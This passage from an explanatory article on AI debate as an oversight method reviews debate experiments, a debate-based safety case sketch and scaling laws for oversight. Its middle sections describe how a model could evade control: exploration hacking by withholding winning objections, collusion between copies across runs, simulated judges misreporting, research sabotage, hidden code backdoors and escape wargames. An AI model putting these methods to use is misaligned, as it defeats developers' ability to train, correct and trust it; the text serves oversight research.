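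Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to the starting point. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, and before training their model could already solve most of them and tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by limiting how long it could reason. The model Kenton and colleagues used was more capable, but its problems were harder, and it still had to learn to solve them and to criticise solutions. They also updated all of the model's parameters.

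This explanation is plausible, because if nearly every solution is right, a challenger finds few real errors and can win only by inventing some. But nobody has tested it by changing the difficulty alone, and the two experiments also had different rules. The experts in the other experiment could write up to 768 tokens per turn, several times the longest critique that Kenton and colleagues allowed. The length limit and who has the last word may matter as much as the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues based their main comparison on a single random seed. They suggest penalising false objections or having both experts write their final statements at the same time.

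### Does the challenger need training at all?

If challengers tend to learn bad habits, a developer might prefer to train only the recommender. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 using best-of-*N* selection as a stand-in for training, each time selecting the answer the judge scored highest.

For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That is more than 50,000 texts and cost about $500 per problem. A weaker model then scored the possible debates. With all the scores available, the researchers could calculate the effect of more or less selection on either side. If *N* solutions are ranked from worst to best, and someone draws *n* of them at random with replacement and keeps the best, the solution with rank *k* comes out with probability

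(*k*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The first term is the chance that none of the draws ranks above *k*, and the second is the chance that they all rank below it. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top-ranked solution is selected about 18% of the time. The same formula, with the ranking reversed, is used to select the critiques that hurt the recommender most.

The main comparison covered 28 problems from three areas:

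| | Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone | Adding a critique | Adding a rebuttal as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Accuracy falls | Helps | Helps further |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Helps | Helps further |
| Formal proofs in Lean | Accuracy falls | Helps | Hurts |

Part of debate's benefit could have come from the extra text, so the researchers also let the recommender think for longer. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking helped more with the Lean proofs.

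In all three areas, selecting the strongest critiques or rebuttals made almost no difference to accuracy compared with using ordinary ones from the unselected model. Arcadia Alignment leaves open whether training the challenger could help. The estimates were too noisy to detect a small benefit, and one might appear only after the recommender had learned to beat an ordinary challenger. The experts also couldn't reason privately, so a challenger often claimed several errors and then withdrew the claims, which could make the judge doubt a real error the challenger found afterwards.

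This can be reconciled with the preliminary finding of Kenton and colleagues that a frozen challenger brought no benefit. Best-of-*N* selects among answers to one problem at a time, whereas training can find a trick that works on every problem. A recommender trained long enough against a frozen challenger can learn which errors the challenger overlooks, just as it can learn the weaknesses of a frozen judge. Selecting among 50 solutions is much less likely to uncover such a pattern.

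The frozen challengers also came from separate models, so the result may reflect which models Kenton and colleagues used. A fairer test would compare two recommenders under the same judge and word limit, one trained against a frozen copy of its own starting model and the other against a challenger that also learns.

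## What more is needed when the experts far exceed the judge

A debate protocol that rewards honesty doesn't by itself make a system trustworthy. The developer also has to know that training found the honest strategy, that the model keeps using it after deployment, and that its remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving) sets out the full argument, including the parts nobody can yet support.

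The example is a fairly contained use of AI. An AI company has a model slightly better than its human researchers and uses two copies of it for AI research. One copy answers developers' questions and can't run code. The other works in an offline data centre, where it can use the computers as it likes for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The analysis focuses mainly on the danger of sabotage, such as faking data or reporting false results.

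To show that this research agent is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought both experts close to their best strategies in the debate game.
2. When both experts play that well, the model gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the model is in use.
4. An agent that is wrong so rarely can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

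"Honest" in this argument means only that the answers are correct. If any one of the claims is false, the conclusion doesn't follow.

### What the debate game must guarantee

The company can't directly check that good play leads to correct answers, because it needs debate for questions whose answers people can't check. So Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a procedure that would take far too long to run. The procedure lists every possible argument and counterargument, and a judge evaluates the end of every branch. Debate has to give nearly the same answers as this procedure, and the procedure's answers have to be mostly true.

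The sketch runs the match between the two using the prover-estimator protocol, which is meant to stop obfuscated arguments from winning. Whether the full procedure finds the truth depends partly on the judges being free of systematic errors, but it could fail even with good judges because some truths may have no step-by-step defence. For example, a researcher who has seen hundreds of similar projects may sense that a project will fail but be unable to prove it.

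A false claim may also have a defence that looks sound. For example, an expert can give one word two meanings, as in the physics debates at OpenAI. If each meaning is used in a separate branch, a judge who sees only the end of one branch may find nothing wrong. Cross-examination can expose the double meaning, but the prover-estimator protocol doesn't include it. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol will combine the two. They also suggest letting experts block claims on which people are likely to be biased.

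### When a model avoids an argument that would win

The claim about training is harder to support than it looks. When the reward stops rising, a developer can't tell from that alone whether the experts have found their best strategies or are avoiding them.

Exploration hacking is the deliberate version of this. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, so a model that understands its training can keep a behaviour from becoming more common by not trying it. Suppose the model, as challenger, could raise an objection that exposes a certain kind of false research result, but is trying to keep that objection hidden. If it raises the objection once in 1,000 attempts, the objection will soon appear in training and be rewarded. At once in a million attempts, there is a 92% chance that the objection never appears in a training run of 80,000 attempts.

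The recommender can then keep winning by reporting that kind of false result. The game fails because its guarantees assume that each expert replies as well as it can. Beth Barnes said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a debater's victory is evidence for its answer only if the opponent raises the relevant criticisms. A judge who reads the transcript can't tell an answer without flaws from one whose flaws the challenger chose not to mention.

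The DeepMind experiment with experts told to mislead doesn't show how serious exploration hacking is, because those models still tried correct answers often enough for training to reward those answers. An exploration hacker would avoid doing that.

Buhl and colleagues want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. Nobody knows how to obtain one, but they list several ideas:

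- Hold the recommender fixed and train the challenger further. If the recommender's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back.
- Let a trusted model make many attempts and keep the best. The model in training should be able to do at least as well.
- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Examine the model's internal structure for signs that some additional training data would change its reward unusually strongly.
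- Build models that hack exploration on purpose, and find out which training methods overcome it.

Each of the two simplest tests has a weakness. Training the challenger further reveals little if it is a copy of the same model and is also holding back. A trusted model's best attempt sets only a minimum, which becomes less informative the further the experts exceed any model the developer trusts.

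The approach still has an advantage over trying to prove that a model has good intentions. The developer only has to find out whether the model is giving up reward, and doesn't have to define "scheming" or determine the model's goals. But the guarantee is only as good as the judge, because a model that explores thoroughly will find any trick the judge rewards, as the recommenders trained without a challenger did.

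A much stronger model might also be capable of gradient hacking, using information about the training process to steer how its own parameters change. Buhl and colleagues assume that a slightly superhuman model can't do this, so their case doesn't cover experts who far exceed the judge in every respect.

### Why opponents might cooperate

The experts could also collude to mislead the judge. Within a single round, a zero-sum reward discourages this. Suppose a recommender will earn 0.9 if the challenger keeps quiet about a flaw and 0.2 if the challenger points it out. Keeping quiet would lower the challenger's reward by 0.7, and the recommender couldn't compensate for this because any gain for one expert is an equal loss for the other.

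Over many rounds, the experts could trade favours. The challenger would stay silent in one round, and its opponent would stay silent in a later round when their roles are reversed. The rewards always add up to the same total, so the experts can't both gain from this, but if the favours are equally valuable, neither loses any reward on average. An expert that cares only about reward therefore has no reason to make such a deal, but one that also wants false results to be accepted can use it to pursue that goal without losing reward.

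Copies of one model are especially likely to share such a goal. They may not need to communicate, since each can predict what the other will do from what it would do itself. Buhl and colleagues raise the possibility that copies of the research agent might coordinate in this way across separate runs, even though the company resets the data centre between runs.

Training makes it hard for copies of a model to collude by staying silent about a flaw. When the algorithm compares several critiques of the same solution, a critique that exposes the flaw gets a higher reward than those that omit it, so such critiques become more common. Collusion therefore survives training only if the copies almost never expose the flaw, which is exploration hacking again. A reliable exploration guarantee would help against both collusion and exploration hacking.

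Models could also collude in ways the zero-sum game does not cover. The model that simulates human judges might misreport their opinions to help the model in training. The agent in the data centre might work secretly with the copy that advises developers. The sketch proposes testing whether the simulated judge could deceive in this way, but any model able to simulate human judges well enough may also be able to deceive. The company would need a separate argument that using the agent and the adviser together adds no risk. It could also look for suspicious patterns across the agent's outputs over long periods.

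A developer could use an unrelated model as the challenger, which might make the two experts less likely to share a goal. But debate needs evenly matched experts, which self-play provides automatically.

### How many errors the company can tolerate

A model may behave well in training and differently in use, either because it meets unfamiliar situations or was only pretending. The sketch deals with this by never ending the training. The company keeps using debates to judge every answer and action, and retrains the model after every *k* steps.

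As a further check on the final paper, the company trains a version of the model to debate whether the paper contains untrue claims, and uses the paper only if it passes all of several debates. For example, if a false paper has a 30% chance of passing one debate, and the debates' errors are independent, it has about a 0.2% chance of passing five. But a true paper with an 80% chance of passing each debate would pass all five only 33% of the time, so the company would discard much good work. Repeating the debate also won't help if the judge always accepts a certain false claim.

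Retraining works only if the model can't do much damage before the next update. Christiano calls such a setting "low-stakes". Let *ρ* be the largest loss that one decision can cause, *T* the total number of decisions, and *ε*′ the model's error rate at the end of training. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the total loss is then at most proportional to

*ρk*√*T* + *ρε*′*T*.

The first term is the loss from adapting to new situations. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the loss per decision falls over time. The second term comes from errors that the debate game doesn't correct, and it grows at the same rate however long retraining continues.

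The company also has to show that the remaining errors are harmless. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent uses each error to do as much damage as possible. They argue that sabotage takes at least *Z* bad actions, and that the agent can't take that many in one run.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run, makes an average of one error per 1,000 actions, and needs five errors in a run to sabotage it. If the errors occur independently, about 0.4% of runs will contain at least five. But an agent that made five errors in every fifth run and none in the others would have the same average error rate and could sabotage 20% of its runs. The argument therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, not just on their average across runs. The argument could also miss a paper that contains only true statements but leaves a false impression.

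None of this covers high-stakes uses, where a few bad actions could be catastrophic. For these, Buhl and colleagues suggest using debate to evaluate several proposed actions before the agent takes one. They also hope that methods for finding situations where a model misbehaves could make training more like real use. They don't think current techniques are enough to make a strong case for safety, but they expect that better ones could strengthen the case considerably.

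*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases more generally. In industries like aviation, engineers are supposed to use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have mostly used it to justify deploying a finished system. The criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to arguments that a model lacks dangerous abilities, because the sketch starts with the choice of training method and continues through deployment.

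### Measuring oversight as the gap grows

The safety case assumes a model only slightly better than people. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues tried to estimate how oversight changes as the model's advantage grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent that is misbehaving.

They measured strength with Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of games. For each game, they used the results between all pairs of models to give each model one rating as overseer and another as opponent. They measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. They then fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general ability.

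In debate, the judge was the overseer and the two debaters were the opponents. More capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. By contrast, when models hid faults in computer programs, general ability helped the opponent much more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

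Engels and colleagues used these lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each line rises by one point per point of general ability, the chance that *n* equal steps all succeed is

(1 + 10<sup>(*D* − *G* + *G*/*n*)/400</sup>)<sup>−*n*</sup>,

where *G* is the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final opponent, and *D* is the final opponent's lead over the first overseer in the game itself. With *G* at 500 and *D* at 300, one step succeeds 15% of the time, two steps 18% and three steps 16%, so two steps are best.

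For each game, they calculated the success rate at a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps:

| Game | What the opponent tries to do | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Convince the judge of a wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Avoid detection as the one hostile player among six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Hide a fault in a program that still passes its tests | 10.0% |
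| Wargames | Escape from an AI company in a simulated story | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge in a debate is estimated to be right less than two percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Debate appears to do far better than the other games because a player who acts at random in those games almost never wins.

The estimates are also long extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so a 400-point gap is wider than the 274 points between the weakest and strongest models in the study. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue without levelling off, and that success at one step doesn't affect the next. It also lets a model that has been successfully overseen serve as the next trusted overseer, although losing one game doesn't make a model trustworthy.

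The debates used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and the models in the games deceived because they were instructed to. Engels and colleagues call the work a first small step. It offers a way to measure how fast oversight weakens, but its percentages are poor forecasts for much stronger systems.

### Experts who don't think like people

A rating reduces the gap between expert and judge to one number. Christiano thought the size of the gap might matter less than the kind of mind the expert has. In the Arbital post, he points out that experts with plenty of time are already far more capable than laypeople with little. He expected human contributions to AI control to be irrelevant by the time AI systems have that large a lead over their users. Human experts may therefore be able to imitate the gap that people need to bridge, although they can't change their own way of thinking.

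His other worry was that human experts may "play nice" or be bad at deceiving. Christiano thought developers might be able to build AI systems that are also bad at deceiving, but that this would take extra work.

He also distinguished people's ability to evaluate explanations from AI systems' ability to give them. Debate needs both, but experiments with human experts can test only the first.

Irving was more hopeful about explanation. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), he said he didn't expect "magic in decision making". He expected that a very smart person with a better way of deciding something could explain their reasons to him. He granted that an expert's stated reasons may not be the ones that led to the answer, but hoped that bringing out all the relevant arguments would still improve the decision.

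He described a debate in which two experts in quantum computing argued before a judge who didn't know the subject. The question was whether quantum computers can solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. An expert who misstates the definition of NP loses at once, because the opponent can point to Wikipedia. An expert who claims that quantum computers can solve all these problems has to name an algorithm, and the opponent can then attack its details until the dispute comes down to simple algebra.

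This works because other people have already defined the concepts and written them down. A model that reaches a conclusion using its own concepts may have no such reference to cite. The safety case has the same difficulty with conclusions that come from long experience, since spelling them out step by step might take an enormous argument. Irving's expectation may be right for many questions, but a debate between physicists can't show that it holds for an unfamiliar kind of mind.

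### Yudkowsky and Irving in August 2026

At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Irving defended his more hopeful view in a 90-minute debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone. By then, Irving had co-founded Resolution, which 80,000 Hours describes as a new research organisation working on aligning superintelligence.

*Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records that Yudkowsky and Irving began by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject, and raised a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said that "superalignment", the alignment of superhuman systems, was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors." Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Resolution's work might help, and later scalable oversight in depth.

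The safety case that Irving co-wrote makes a more limited claim than the one Yudkowsky rejects. It covers a slightly superhuman model in a low-stakes setting, and important parts are acknowledged to be missing. It addresses stronger systems indirectly, since such a model could help with the alignment research needed before anyone builds a more dangerous one. Yudkowsky's claim could therefore be true even if the safety case succeeded, because the step from the first model to the later ones might still fail.

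Experiments could strengthen or weaken Irving's side of the argument. The questions in the sketch are whether debate measurably improves performance, whether training reliably reaches the best strategies, and whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice. Good results would make the early, low-stakes use more credible. They would be weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's claim, partly because they would come from models that people can still check, and partly because the claim is also about institutions.

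The safety case also depends on institutions. A company has to keep retraining the agent, resetting the data centre and discarding papers that fail a check, even when this delays its research. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the company commit to regular external verification that it is doing so.
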